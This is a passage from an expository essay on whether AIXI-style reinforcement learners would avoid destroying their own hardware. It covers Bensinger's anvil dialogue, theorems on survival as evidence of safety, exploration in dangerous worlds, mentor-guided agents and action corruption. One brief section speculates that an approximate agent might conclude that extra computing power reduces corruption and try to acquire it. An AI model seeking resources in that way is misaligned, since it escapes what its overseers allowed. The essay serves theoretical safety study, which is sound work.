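| Blanks | A black frame and zero reward at every step | 0 |
| As usual | A view of the flattened cabinet, the usual rewards and the gain g | 10 + g |

The value of tipping the weight is the probability of the third forecast multiplied by 10 + g. If g is 1 and the third forecast has a probability of 80%, tipping is worth 0.8 × 11 = 8.8. The robot leaves the weight alone because doing so is worth 10. The split of the other 20% between an ended stream and endless blanks doesn't affect this choice. With the same g, the robot tips the weight only if it gives the third forecast a probability above 10/11, or about 91%.

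An agent that could not represent the end of its percepts would therefore act just as cautiously if it expected blank percepts instead. What AIXI does with the anvil depends on whether its evidence and its preference for short programs would lead it away from the third forecast, not on whether it can represent having no more percepts.

The first two forecasts are equal only if a blank percept has zero reward. Suppose the robot's rewards reach it as a voltage on a wire. If a dead wire reads as 0, blanks are worth nothing. But an engineer could design the system so that a dead wire reads as 1, and a robot that had learned this would expect as much reward after being wrecked as from its ordinary work.

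AIXI can also have reason to avoid the anvil if it expects its percepts to continue. A commenter called V_V described hypotheses in the form of programs that accept one more action from AIXI, then ignore its later actions and let a subroutine act in its place. If that one action drops an anvil on the machine that runs the subroutine, later rewards fall. If an unattended robot would earn only 0.2 per step, a future without control would be worth 2, compared with 10 for leaving the anvil alone.

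Xia similarly suggests that AIXI could learn to protect its body because a broken motor gives it less influence over its rewards. Rob B answers that AIXI might expect to influence the world in another way, perhaps by lifting objects by telepathy once its clumsy body was out of the way. Tyrrell McAllister, another commenter, asks why a powerful learner should think telepathy more likely than becoming a spirit cut off from the world, given all it had seen of bodies and their effects.

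### The cost of an ending in bits

Rob B's main argument against the first two forecasts is that for any program that reproduces the robot's history and then outputs DEATH forever, some shorter program reproduces the same history and then continues with more of the same. AIXI has never seen its percepts end, so nothing in its history favors the longer program.

How much this matters depends on the number of extra bits, which Rob B doesn't estimate. Each bit halves a hypothesis's weight. If the mixture contained only an ending and a continuation, and the ending's program were k bits longer, the odds against the ending would be 2ᵏ to 1. The robot in the example would then tip the weight whenever

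g > 10 / 2ᵏ.

With three extra bits, the robot would tip the weight only for a gain of more than 1.25, but with ten, a gain of 0.01 would be enough.

Xia offers a counterexample to the idea that AIXI could never expect an ending. After the sequence 12, 10, 8, 6, 4, one of AIXI's best predictions should be 2, followed by zeros forever. Rob B replies that a change from small numbers to zero is too mild. He argues that for a Cartesian agent, predicting the end of a sequence of numbers is more like predicting that the next item will be the word PINEAPPLE. Xia answers that the zeros are enough, and that Rob B has conceded a case in which AIXI would confidently expect them to go on forever. In the table, endless zero reward deters the robot as strongly as an ended stream, which supports Xia's answer.

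Rob B then gives a better answer, which is that before AIXI jumps off a cliff, it will have had a long and complicated history that looks nothing like a countdown. Every earlier run of zeros eventually gave way to a 1, and every punishment stopped. Rob B compares the agent to someone whose toaster has burned and cut them in implausible ways all morning. That person has good reason to expect another injury but little reason to think the next slice of toast will end the universe.

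The comparison assumes that AIXI knows of no mechanism linking the cabinet to its percepts. Cyan disagreed with Bensinger because a robot that has studied its surroundings may know a great deal about such mechanisms. Cyan thought that a long history would favour programs that model the physical world, and that a program predicting normal percepts after the destruction of AIXI's hardware would be longer because it would need a special exception for that one piece of matter.

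A program of the kind Cyan has in mind might simulate the room and take each percept from the signals arriving inside the cabinet. Once the weight has crushed the cabinet, no signals arrive and the same rule gives blanks. The program doesn't need an instruction to halt, so the length that instruction would add is irrelevant. To predict normal percepts, it would need extra code to detect the damage and generate the missing pictures.

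Another physical program might take the percepts directly from the robot's camera, before they travel along the cable to the cabinet. If the cable has always worked, this program fits the past just as well as the first, and it may be no longer. But if the camera survives the impact, the program predicts a clear view of the flattened cabinet. The program could similarly take the rewards from the supervisor's keypad and predict that they will continue. A detailed knowledge of physics is therefore not enough for AIXI to predict whether its percepts will end. It also needs evidence about where in the physical world they come from, which it might get if a loose cable once blacked out the picture while the camera was still running.

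Another commenter, itaibn0, made the related objection to Cyan that any program that predicts AIXI's percepts has to single out the part of the universe that supplies them, so it already treats that part as special. Cyan replied that this special treatment can be learned from experience and agrees with physics, unlike an exception that lets percepts survive the destruction of the hardware. Rob B assumes the opposite in the dialogue. He expects every physicalist program to have a simpler counterpart that gives the same account of the past and then predicts something unphysical.

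The discussion ended with two conflicting intuitions about the lengths of programs that nobody has written down. The disagreement would be hard to settle, because no algorithm can find the shortest program for every history. The lengths also depend on the programming language, which AIXI's definition does not specify. A different language could make the program for one forecast several bits shorter than the program for another, and in the example three extra bits are enough to make the robot tip the weight for a gain of 2.

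### Changing the weights by hand

If AIXI gives death too little weight, its designers could try to correct this. Xia first suggests that a limited planning horizon already has the right effect, since an agent that ignores all rewards after a certain date is effectively dead from then on. Rob B points out that the programmer fixes this date in advance, while an accident can destroy the agent long before then.

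Xia then proposes deleting every hypothesis that predicts more than the minimum reward after a clear sign of imminent death. This would work if somebody could define the signs. AIXI receives only strings of numbers, so the programmer would have to list in advance every sequence of camera images that might come just before a fatal accident.

A stranger proposal is to start AIXI's existence in a simulated hell. If its first percepts were awful and seemed to come from before its body existed, AIXI might expect to return to them if the body were destroyed, and so protect it. Rob B expects this false belief to distort AIXI's other predictions too. If AIXI investigated, it might discover that people had put it in the simulation for a while and conclude that the experience had nothing to do with anvils.

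These proposals try to change AIXI's forecast without giving it better evidence about its body. Xia also suggests training AIXI with small punishments near danger, which would give it relevant experience before an accident. Unlike inserting a general fear of death, this could teach AIXI which situations are dangerous.

### The first anvil is also the last

Some of the difficulty would remain even for an agent with good hypotheses about its own hardware. Any agent that learns by trial and error can destroy itself before it learns that an action is fatal. Cyan observed that this kind of mistake would long since have maimed or killed his children if their parents hadn't watched over them. Children need that supervision even though they are physical beings who don't follow a misleading Cartesian formula.

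Bensinger agreed. He wrote that even an agent that can reason about itself as a physical object needs a large and representative set of data, so the right architecture is necessary but not sufficient. He added that his criticism would be "very wrong" if AIXI began without a conception of death but eventually arrived at one.

In another exchange, Bensinger distinguished two reasons an agent might drop an anvil on its own head. It might be a newborn that has never seen anything dangerous happen, or a Cartesian agent that has seen a great deal but began with the wrong assumptions. AIXI is supposed to make only the first kind of mistake, because its hypotheses and their initial weights are meant to be so good that only a lack of data can cause its mistakes. Bensinger objected that these initial weights are themselves biased.

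In the anvil case, the two kinds of mistake are hard to tell apart. Suppose that three programs make identical predictions until the moment of impact. After that, the first predicts that percepts end, the second predicts blank percepts, and the third predicts that percepts continue as usual. Every percept before the impact changes the programs' weights by the same factor, so the ratios between them stay the same. If the weights start in the ratio 1:3:16, the third program still has a probability of 80% when the robot reaches for the anvil, however long it has studied the room.

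Soares notes that Solomonoff's predictions converge to the true probabilities in any computable environment, but this guarantee covers only the percepts the agent goes on to receive. If the first impact ends the stream of percepts, no later percept can correct the forecast.

Experience can still help if the programs differ before the impact. The program that takes percepts from the camera and the one that takes them from the cabinet make different predictions about a loose cable. After one blackout with the camera still running, the first program has failed and AIXI drops it. People similarly learn about death without dying, by seeing what happens to others. So the general problem of trial and error explains why AIXI might need protection early on, but it doesn't show that AIXI would make good use of the evidence later.

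### People who believed in souls

Hutter has long held that AIXI would not drop an anvil on its head. According to Wyeth, he reasons that Cartesian dualism isn't a problem for people in practice, because they historically believed in a soul separate from the body and mostly got along fine. On this view, an agent can have the wrong theory of its own mind and still know to avoid destroying its body.

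In a comment under Bensinger's dialogue, Wyeth summarised how Hutter thinks AIXI would acquire this knowledge. Just as someone writing on paper can see both the words and their own hand, AIXI would watch its actions through its camera and form a model of its hardware from their visible results. The model might leave out the part that produces and stores the actions, but Hutter doesn't expect the anvil problem to matter in practice.

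V_V had made a similar argument about religious believers, who wear helmets, go to hospital when ill and spend a lot of money to stay alive. Lumifer, another commenter, objected that most religions with a heaven also forbid suicide, so a deliberate death would lead somewhere worse. V_V answered that the ban doesn't explain why believers work so hard to avoid dying by accident or disease. In V_V's view, the ban exists to reconcile what believers say about death with the belief they act on, which is that death is bad.

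That answer weakens the comparison with AIXI. If believers act on an unspoken conviction that death is bad, their survival shows that people can avoid harm while professing dualism, but not that an agent whose predictions are entirely dualist would avoid it too. Bensinger made a similar reply to a commenter who thought that humans understand death no better than AIXI does. If that were true of adults, he wrote, they would routinely, and literally, drop anvils on their heads. Rob B adds that even people, who can conceive of death, sometimes hope for something better after it.

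Pain also restrains people, as the reader who objected to Wyeth's post pointed out, and so does an inherited fear of heights. AIXI has neither unless its designers supply them.

Hutter's account of self-observation is the more promising part of his case, and it doesn't depend on the analogy with believers. He allows AIXI to leave one part of the hardware out of its model, the computer in the cabinet. To avoid the anvil, AIXI doesn't have to know how that computer works, but it must expect its rewards to stop or its actions to lose their effect when the computer breaks. It can't learn this by watching the robot's hand hold a pen.

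## What does an agent learn about its risk of death from having survived?

A Bayesian agent can treat its own survival as evidence that it is safe, but only if its hypotheses disagree about the risk it has just run. The falling weight gave the robot no such evidence, because the three programs agreed on everything up to the impact. But many dangers carry some risk at every step, and two hypotheses that disagree about that risk also disagree about how likely another percept is to arrive. Each percept that arrives makes the lower-risk hypothesis more probable relative to the other, but if the stream ends, the agent receives no percept that would favour the higher-risk one.

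### Belief in a safe world and in a risky one

Martin and colleagues prove three theorems about how this affects AIXI. They call an environment safe if it never carries a risk of death, and risky otherwise. AIXI's own estimate of the risk is the semimeasure loss of its mixture.

By Theorem 9, AIXI's estimated risk of death goes to zero with probability 1 in any safe, computable environment, whatever actions it takes. The proof relies on the mixture's predictions converging to the true probabilities. In a safe environment the true probabilities always sum to 1, so the sum of AIXI's probabilities must converge to 1.

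Theorem 10 compares a risky environment μ with its normalised version, μ_norm, a deathless twin that gives the same percepts in the same proportions. A Bayesian agent multiplies each hypothesis's weight by the probability that the hypothesis gave to the percept it has just received. The twin's probabilities are those of μ divided by their sum, which is 1 minus the risk L at that step. After any percept, therefore,

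new ratio = old ratio × (1 − L),

where the ratio is the weight of μ divided by the weight of its twin. In the cleaning robot's forecast, the missing probability is 0.2, so either percept multiplies the ratio by 0.8. The ratio stays the same at a step without risk and falls at a step with risk, but it can never rise. Only the agent's death would favour μ over the twin.

Suppose that an agent starts with equal belief in a risk of 10% per step and in no risk at all, and that the two hypotheses agree on everything else:

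| Steps survived | Chance of surviving so long if the risk is real | Belief in the risky environment | Estimated risk at the next step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 50% | 5% |
| 10 | 35% | 26% | 2.6% |
| 20 | 12% | 11% | 1.1% |
| 50 | 0.5% | 0.5% | 0.05% |

If the agent is in the risky environment, the true risk is still 10% in every row. Martin and colleagues call it counterintuitive that AIXI becomes more confident that there is no risk as it faces more risk.

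The agent's reasoning is still sound. If 1,000 such agents started in each environment, about 122 in the risky one and all 1,000 in the safe one would survive 20 steps. Of these 1,122 survivors, 11% would be in the risky environment, which matches the probability each survivor assigns to being there. The belief is badly wrong only for the 122, and most agents in the risky environment would die before becoming so confident that they were in the safe one.

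AIXI's starting weights would rarely be equal. If the program for the risky environment were ten bits shorter than the twin's, AIXI would start with odds of 1,024 to 1 in favour of the risky environment. At a 10% risk of death per step, it would have to survive 66 steps before the two hypotheses became equally likely, and its chance of surviving that long would be about one in a thousand.

### Does the estimated risk really vanish?

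Theorem 11 states that AIXI's estimated risk of death goes to zero with μ-probability 1, even when the true environment μ is risky. The theorem assumes that μ is computable and, unlike Theorems 9 and 10, depends on AIXI's particular starting weights.

The proof adds up the expected squared differences between AIXI's forecasts and the twin's over all steps. Since μ never gives a history more probability than the twin does, the sum weighted by μ is at most the sum weighted by the twin. Solomonoff's theory limits the second sum to

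ln 2 × K(μ_norm),

where K(μ_norm) is the length in bits of the shortest program for the twin. A sum of infinitely many terms that are never negative can be finite only if the terms go to zero. Martin and colleagues conclude that AIXI's forecasts approach the twin's, and that its estimated risk therefore vanishes.

This conclusion is weaker than it looks, because the weight μ gives each term includes the chance that the agent is still alive. With a constant risk of 10%, those chances are 1, 0.9, 0.81 and so on, and they sum to 10. The squared difference for any one percept is at most 1, so the weighted sum is at most 10 whatever the agent believes, even if it became convinced that every step was about to kill it.

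The theorem's truth also depends on what "with μ-probability 1" means, because under a constant risk of death, all endless streams together have probability zero. If the phrase means that the estimate goes to zero on a set of endless streams with probability 1, the theorem is false in this case. If it means that the exceptions have probability zero, the theorem is true but uninformative, because the opposite claim would be true in the same sense.

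The theorem is more informative if the risk shrinks quickly. With risks of 1/4, 1/9, 1/16 and so on, the agent has an even chance of living forever. But the true risk also goes to zero, so an agent whose estimate does the same has made no mistake. This holds generally, because the endless streams on which the risks add up to infinity have total probability zero under μ. The probability under μ that an agent lives forever while its risk does not go to zero is therefore zero.

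The bound weighted by the twin implies something more informative, that the estimated risk goes to zero with probability 1 under μ_norm. Streams never end under μ_norm, so this result describes what AIXI would come to believe if percepts like those of μ kept arriving. The bound also applies to finite lives. Suppose that only one percept is possible and that the twin's program is 100 bits long. The squared difference at each step is then the square of the estimated risk, and these squares add up to at most 69. AIXI can therefore estimate the risk at 10% or higher on at most about 6,900 steps, however long it lives.

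An agent with a real 10% risk of death at each step has only about one chance in 38,000 of surviving 100 steps, so this limit would hardly ever matter to it. The step-by-step ratio in Theorem 10 is more informative about agents with ordinary lifespans, and it needs no assumption about what happens in the limit.

### The cliff that nobody jumps from

AIXI's growing confidence applies only to the actions it takes. In an example from Martin and colleagues, an agent near a cliff can either stay put, which is always safe, or jump, which is certain to end its stream of percepts. AIXI always stays put, so it never takes a risk and the ratio in Theorem 10 never changes. It expects to go on living but continues to believe that it might die if it jumped. It could become sure that it was immortal only by taking risks and surviving.

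The example assumes that AIXI never jumps. An agent that knew the true environment wouldn't jump if staying put had a positive value, but AIXI's choice depends on its beliefs. Suppose that staying put gives a reward of 1 at every step, the discount factor is 0.9, and AIXI considers a jump equally likely to be fatal or harmless. If it expects rewards of 1 after a harmless jump, jumping is worth 5 and staying put is worth 10, so AIXI stays put and never learns whether jumping is fatal. If it expects rewards of 3, jumping is worth 15, so AIXI jumps. The definition of the twin doesn't settle which rewards would follow a harmless jump, because when death is certain there is no probability left to rescale.

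When death is less than certain, a small difference in starting beliefs can determine whether an agent ever tests them. In the perilous environment, suppose the agent doesn't know whether action 2 carries a risk of one half or no risk. Always choosing action 2 is worth 2/3 with the risk and 2 without it, while the safe action is worth 1. Action 2 is therefore the better choice if the agent's belief in the risk is below 75%. An agent that starts at 80% never tries action 2, so its belief stays at 80%. An agent that starts at 70% tries it, and if it survives three times, its belief in the risk falls to 23%. If the risk is real, only one agent in eight survives three times.

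### Is one's own survival evidence of safety?

Martin and colleagues attribute AIXI's growing confidence to an observation selection effect. *A Primer on the Anthropic Principle*, the opening chapter of the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Anthropic Bias*, introduces such effects with the example of a fishing net. If the net can't hold fish shorter than six inches, a catch of only longer fish is no evidence about whether there are smaller ones in the water. Observation selection effects arise similarly, because somebody has to exist to make an observation. Intelligent observers always find that intelligent life arose on their planet, so they can't infer from this whether such life is common or rare.

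Bostrom adds that the fact is neutral only if both hypotheses predict that intelligent life would arise somewhere. If one hypothesis makes life so improbable that it would probably have arisen nowhere, the existence of observers counts against that hypothesis. Similarly, a lone agent facing a 10% risk of death would probably not survive to receive a twentieth percept, so receiving one counts against the hypothesis that the risk is that high.

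Milan Ćirković, Anders Sandberg and Bostrom were more suspicious of survival as evidence. They argued in 2010 that, for events certain to wipe out humanity, "we should have no confidence in historically based probability estimates", because people could never find such an event in their own past, however common it was.

Thomas (2024), in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, replies that beliefs should depend on the evidence people have, whether or not they could have had different evidence. He changes the fishing example so that someone designed the net to catch every fish in the pond. The net still couldn't hold a small fish, but its six-inch holes are now evidence that the pond contains none.

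Thomas's main example concerns volcanic eruptions that can end life on Earth. In the simplest case, every eruption is fatal. Jack belongs to a late generation of Earthlings and knows that no eruption has happened. Thomas argues that Jack should consider eruptions very rare, just as someone who sees a coin land tails 1,000 times should conclude that it rarely lands heads. Jill knows the same history but lives on Mars, where eruptions on Earth can't harm her. She can clearly count Earth's long survival as evidence of low risk. Jack knows everything relevant that Jill knows, and the fact that he is Jack has no bearing on volcanoes.

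An engineer who watched the robot from a safe distance would be in Jill's position. If the engineer also started out thinking the 10% risk was as likely as not to be real, 20 safe steps would lower that probability to 11% for the engineer too. The engineer's estimate can later differ from the robot's, because the engineer may see the robot destroyed.

In the general version of the example, life has some chance of surviving each eruption. Thomas concludes that the record of past eruptions is a reliable guide to their true rate because two effects cancel out. Suppose that an eruption occurs in half of all generations and that life has a 10% chance of surviving it. Survivors would typically find eruptions in only one generation in 11, which understates the true rate by a factor of 5.5. Taken alone, this effect would be a reason to correct the record upward. However, life has only a 55% chance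 of getting through each generation at the higher rate, compared with 92% if the true rate is one in 11, so a long history of survival is strong evidence for the lower rate.

*Firing squads and fine-tuning* (2005) defends a similar position against the philosopher Elliott Sober. A prisoner who survives a firing squad can reasonably suspect that the marksmen meant to miss, even though he could not have observed his own death. Treating survival as background information, rather than as something to explain, would rule out that inference. *Anthropics made easy?* applies Bayes' rule to the Cold War. Survival was more likely if the period was safe than if it was dangerous, so having survived is evidence, though not proof, that it was safe.

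Thomas expects some philosophers to reject his assumption that ordinary reasoning about chances still holds when an outcome affects how many observers will ever exist. This dispute doesn't apply to AIXI, because AIXI has no beliefs about which observer it is. It applies Bayes' rule to its percepts, so survival is evidence about its risk of death whenever its hypotheses assign different probabilities to death.

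### Agents that try everything

An agent that gives up an action too early may miss a large reward, so theorists have designed agents that never entirely stop exploring. *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (Cohen, Catt and Hutter, 2020) shows how this harms agents in a dangerous world. An agent is strongly asymptotically optimal if, in every computable environment, the value of its policy approaches the best value still available from its current position. This standard ignores opportunities the agent has already lost. An agent stuck in a trap meets it easily, because no action available there would do better.

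Cohen and colleagues prove that the agent must try everything, assuming that rewards lie between 0 and 1 and that the true environment contains no "heaven", meaning no course of action whose value approaches 1. Suppose that a robot has driven along a narrow ledge five times. Some computable environment matches the robot's experience so far but gives the maximum reward forever after a sixth drive. If the robot never made a sixth drive, it would fail in that environment, so it must eventually drive along the ledge again. The same argument applies to the seventh drive and every later one.

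If each drive carries at least a 1% chance of destruction, the robot has less than a 1% chance of surviving 500 drives, and the chance keeps shrinking toward zero. The general theorem is that, with probability 1, every event either happens or becomes inaccessible. An event becomes inaccessible when the agent stops meeting any recognisable situation in which some fixed plan would have a real chance of causing it. For destruction, this means that the agent is eventually either destroyed or unable to destroy itself.

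Cohen and colleagues call an agent "incapacitated" in the second case. They reason that an advanced agent in the real world would have to lose much of its power to become unable to destroy itself. They concede that the word doesn't suit a chess program. It wouldn't suit a robot in a carefully padded room either.

The environments in this proof never stop sending percepts. The theorem applies to any event, so Cohen and colleagues do not need to choose one definition of destruction. It could mean that all later rewards are zero, or that the agent's actions no longer affect its percepts. A second theorem covers agents that are optimal only on average over time. Its conclusion is slightly weaker and concerns situations that make up a lasting share of the agent's life.

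These theorems don't apply to AIXI, because it isn't asymptotically optimal and may stop exploring. Cohen and colleagues illustrate this with a safe action that always gives a reward of 1/2 and an uncertain one that gives 0 until some unknown date and 1 afterwards. A simplified AIXI initially believes there is a 50% chance that the date never comes. With a discount factor of 0.9, and with values scaled to lie between 0 and 1, trying the uncertain action at the start is worth 0.5875, compared with 0.5 for never trying it. If the agent tries it at step 100 and gets nothing, it becomes 99% sure that the date never comes. Another attempt is then worth at most about 0.46, so the agent never tries it again, perhaps wrongly.

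One author recalls wondering as a child whether he could fly if he jumped from high enough. He never tried it, and it bothered him that he might be missing something wonderful. Like the agent at the cliff, he stayed safe by not finding out.

### Asking someone who knows the danger

An agent can also learn from somebody who already knows what to avoid. Cohen and colleagues designed an agent called Mentee that leaves exploration to a mentor. At each step, Mentee hands control to the mentor with a probability that is higher when it expects to learn more by doing so. Otherwise, it takes the action that looks best given its current beliefs. In the long run, this probability goes to zero, and Mentee earns at least as much reward as the mentor would from the same position.

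They tested Mentee on a grid of 100 squares, where each square had a 20% chance of holding a trap that gave a reward of −30 forever. The mentor knew where the traps were but otherwise moved at random. Over 20 runs, Mentee outperformed both its mentor and three exploring agents, which kept exploring until they fell into traps. Mentee handed control to the mentor on about 7% of steps. The guarantee covers only exploration, so Mentee may still destroy itself with an action it mistakenly believes is good.

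In *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024) proved that, in general, an agent must either ask a mentor for help constantly or be nearly certain to cause a catastrophe. But if the mentor's policy belongs to a family that the agent could learn in an ordinary, harmless setting, the agent can become almost as safe as the mentor while asking less and less often.

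In *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025) extended this to agents that must also earn reward. They begin with a choice between two actions, one leading to high reward forever and the other to low reward forever. An agent can't tell which is which without help. They also criticise asymptotic optimality for counting an agent that picks the bad action as a success from then on.

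In Plaut and colleagues' model of avoiding catastrophe, the agent learns only from a mentor's answers. They point out that in the real world nobody observes the true probability of a catastrophe, only whether one occurred. The agent acts on its own if it has already asked about a similar situation and the mentor chose the action it now plans to take. Otherwise, it asks the mentor. This assumes that an action the mentor chose in one situation is nearly as safe in a similar one, and that the agent can measure how similar two situations are. Under these and some standard assumptions, the agent's average shortfall from the mentor's reward goes to zero, even though some mistakes are permanent and nobody resets the agent.

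The number of questions depends heavily on how many dimensions a description of the agent's situation needs. With n dimensions, the bound on questions over T steps grows as

T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)).

Leaving aside constant factors, that is about 32,000 questions in a million steps for one dimension and about 530,000 for ten.

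## Can an agent learn from lesser damage that destruction would be final?

An agent can learn much from lesser damage, but nobody has proved that AIXI or any of its variants would conclude that destruction is final. Engineers could punish the cleaning robot when it approaches a danger, give it a sense of pain, let it watch a weight crush another robot, or briefly disturb its own computer. What AIXI learns from these experiences depends on its hypotheses, and in the usual version none of them describes the cabinet as choosing the robot's actions.

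### Punishment before the accident

In Bensinger's dialogue, Xia wants to solve the anvil problem with rewards, without changing AIXI's initial hypotheses. Hutter had suggested that a person could watch AIXI and press a button to reward good decisions. Xia adds a punishment button, which the person would press as AIXI began to lift the anvil.

Rob B replies that the expected punishment might have to be about as large as all the reward AIXI could still earn. As before, suppose leaving the weight alone is worth 10 to the robot, and tipping it is worth 11 because the robot expects its percepts to continue. An expected punishment of slightly more than 1 would stop it, but the engineers don't know how large a reward the robot may later expect. To make the impact look as bad as the end of its percepts, the expected punishment must cancel the whole 11. If the robot thinks it has only a 10% chance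 of being caught, the punishment itself must be 110. Rob B worries that fear of such a punishment would dominate everything AIXI does.

The threat is also a bluff, because nobody can punish the robot once the anvil has crushed its computer. The engineers would be relying on an excellent predictor to keep making a false prediction. Rob B adds that AIXI can see its supervisor's hands. If every punishment follows a hand movement toward the button, a hypothesis that links punishment to the hand fits the record at least as well as one that links it to the anvil. The hand hypothesis predicts no punishment when the supervisor is out of the room.

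### Pain, and people who don't feel it

Pain sensors would remove the need for a supervisor. Wyeth told a reader in the comments on the post that designers would normally lower an agent's reward when its body was at risk. Designers can connect sensors in the body directly to the reward, so nobody would have to explain to AIXI what its body was, which the reader doubted was possible. AIXI would receive pain long before it knew what the signals meant, and would learn to avoid it as its model of the world improved.

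Wyeth mentions negative rewards and smaller positive rewards as alternatives. If a damaged joint made every later reward negative, a robot that expects the weight to end its percepts would tip the weight. If the rewards shrank but stayed positive, the robot would still have a reason to protect itself.

Another commenter objected to Hutter's comparison with people who believe in souls. The commenter argued that human survival doesn't show that an agent can avoid the anvil without built-in pain, because people who can't feel pain often don't survive. Some blind themselves by poking an eye to see how others react, or die jumping off a roof to impress their friends, the commenter wrote. Others walk on an injured foot until they lose a leg or die from an infection.

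Wyeth replied that Hutter probably hadn't been thinking of people without pain. He agreed that pain signals seem wise, and that without them engineers would have to protect AIXI until it knew enough to protect its own hardware. But he expected a sufficiently intelligent agent that single-mindedly pursued its goal to stay safe without pain. The commenter's cases don't settle whether he is right. Someone who jumps off a roof usually knows that falls can kill, so the cases show that this knowledge is a poor substitute for a warning at every small injury, but they offer little evidence about whether AIXI could acquire it.

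### Watching another machine break

In a comment, Bensinger pointed out that no living person has experienced death, yet people successfully avoid it by generalising from what happens to others.

Suppose the engineers let the robot watch a weight crush an identical robot. It sees the other robot's wheels stop, but it can't see the other robot's percepts stop because it never had access to them. The program that takes the observer's percepts from its camera and the one that takes them from its cabinet both predict that the other robot will stop moving, so the demonstration doesn't change their relative weights.

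The demonstration may still help indirectly. To predict the other robot's behaviour, a program needs a rule for what happens to a crushed cabinet. Applying that rule to the observer's cabinet as well adds little to the program's length, whereas making an exception for the observer might add more.

An experiment on the agent's own hardware would be more direct. One commenter imagined AIXI running on a laptop and noticing that it saw blue whenever it changed a certain bit. It could infer that the laptop produced its experience, and would then protect the laptop from anvils. AIXI can learn this connection because it concerns percepts, as when a loose cable blacks out the robot's picture. But Rob B argues that AIXI could predict the readings of a sensor pointed at its own memory cells and still be certain that damage to its body would never corrupt its memories. It is just as certain that its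 formula will choose its future actions, the belief Wyeth set out to work around.

### Two ways to remember a choice

Suppose an engineer puts an electrode into the robot's cabinet, so that when AIXI's formula selects "left", the wheels receive "right". Wyeth calls this action corruption. AIXI's definition specifies what to do after any history that AIXI's own choices could have produced, but not after a history that includes an action AIXI would not have chosen. Theorists call the second kind of history off-policy.

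The usual extension of AIXI takes the recorded actions as given and adjusts the weight of each hypothesis according to how well it predicted the percepts that followed. Wyeth compares AIXI to someone who watches a clumsy friend play a video game and then takes over the controller. The friend's mistakes are not evidence about the rules. Any sensible hypothesis predicts a right turn after a recorded "right", so AIXI learns nothing about its choices from the electrode.

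Wyeth's alternative ignores the recorded actions. It calculates which action AIXI would have taken first, uses that action and the first percept to calculate the second, and continues this way to the present. A fixed tie-breaking rule ensures that the calculation has only one answer. The agent then plans from a history of intended actions and actual percepts.

| Electrode | Action the formula selects | Action the wheels receive | History if the agent trusts the record | History if the agent recalculates |
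|---|---|---|---|---|
| Off | Left | Left | "Left", then a left turn | "Left", then a left turn |
| On | Left | Right | "Right", then a right turn | "Left", then a right turn |

Suppose one hypothesis predicts that "left" fails 1% of the time whatever anyone does to the cabinet, while another predicts that it fails 90% of the time when the electrode is on. Each failure with the electrode on multiplies the odds in favour of the second hypothesis by 90, so three failures multiply them by 729,000. The odds stay the same for the agent that trusts the record.

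Wyeth thinks the recalculating agent could learn how its cabinet works without concluding that physics controls the robot and its own choices have no effect. When the electrode is off, the formula gives the robot's next action with certainty, but predicting that action from the physics of the cabinet would be extremely difficult. The hypothesis that the agent's choices control the wheels therefore predicts better whenever it is true.

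Wyeth suspects that human memory works more like the recalculating agent. People hear their own words and see their own hands, but these are percepts. In some experiments, researchers predict a decision before the person is aware of making it, which suggests to him that people may reconstruct their choices afterwards instead of storing them. He calls this argument far from rigorous.

### Treating corruption as part of the environment

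Wyeth does prove a theorem about action corruption. Let C(a | history, a′) be the probability that interference turns the chosen action a′ into a. If the agent's policy is π, the actions that reach the environment follow the corrupted policy

π_C(a | history) = Σ C(a | history, a′) × π(a′ | history),

where the sum runs over all actions a′ that the agent might choose. An outside observer sees a corrupted agent in the original environment. The agent can instead regard itself as intact and the environment as larger, with an extra stage that receives its chosen action and sometimes changes it. The theorem states that both descriptions give every sequence of percepts the same probability.

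For example, suppose that turning left earns a reward with probability 0.9 and turning right with probability 0.2. The robot chooses left, and interference changes this to right 30% of the time. To an observer, the robot turns left with probability 0.7 and right with probability 0.3, so it earns the reward with probability

0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.69.

In the larger environment, choosing "left" simply earns the reward with probability 0.69.

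If the interference and the original environment are both computable, so is the larger environment containing both, and AIXI's hypotheses already include it. Wyeth concludes that the recalculating agent deals optimally with any computable corruption. A corollary covers robots that can see in a mirror which action they actually carried out.

Destruction doesn't appear in the theorem, which also doesn't determine how much weight AIXI would give to one kind of interference after seeing another.

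### From an electrode to an anvil

Wyeth argues informally that AIXI could infer from tampering that destruction would be final. In the scenario, engineers show AIXI a lot of data about the world and tamper harmlessly with its computer before giving it powerful machinery. Because the tampering obeys the laws of physics, a program that already contains those laws needs few extra bits to describe how an electrode corrupts AIXI's actions. The same laws suggest that a falling anvil would interfere permanently, possibly leaving AIXI with zero reward forever. AIXI would then avoid the anvil without needing a hypothesis in which the computer makes AIXI's choices.

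Permanent corruption can deter the robot without ending its percepts. Suppose again that a future without control is worth 2, and that tipping the weight is worth 11 if the impact does no harm. If the robot gives permanent corruption a probability p, tipping is worth 2p + 11(1 − p). Leaving the weight alone is worth 10, so the robot prefers that when p is above 1/9, or about 11%. If the impact would end its percepts instead, the threshold would be about 9%.

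The argument is weakest in concluding that the corruption would be permanent. In every harmless test, the robot recovers when the engineer removes the electrode. These results fit a rule that corruption lasts as long as its physical cause, but they also fit a rule that corruption never lasts more than an hour. The first rule may need fewer extra bits in a program that already describes broken machines, though this is another guess about program length. Engineers could provide better evidence by permanently disabling some minor action, which would contradict the one-hour rule without endangering the robot.

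Wyeth expects the modified agent to avoid the anvil but does not claim to have proved it. He considers the argument solid only for a very good physical approximation of AIXI. The argument also depends on the assumption that AIXI gives reasonable weight to any theory that is easy to describe and adopts the theories that predict well.

A real approximation would make mistakes, which is a problem for an agent that recalculates its past. With more computing power, it might disagree with some of its earlier choices and classify them as corrupted. It could then conclude that more computing power reduces corruption, and try to get more. Wyeth couldn't prove whether this would happen, because the approximations might not converge smoothly. A commenter suggested that it is easier for an agent to predict the effects of losing computing power than of gaining it, since it can't work out what a much more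 capable version of itself would do. The agent could still avoid anvils, because they only take computing power away.

### Agents whose code the environment can change

Wyeth keeps AIXI's formula outside the world and lets the agent learn about interference. *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, a 2011 paper by Ring and Orseau, instead considers agents whose code is part of the world, where the environment can read and rewrite it. At each step the environment returns the program that will choose the next action, and the agent takes that program into account when it calculates value. It can therefore predict a change to its own code and account for any resulting loss of value.

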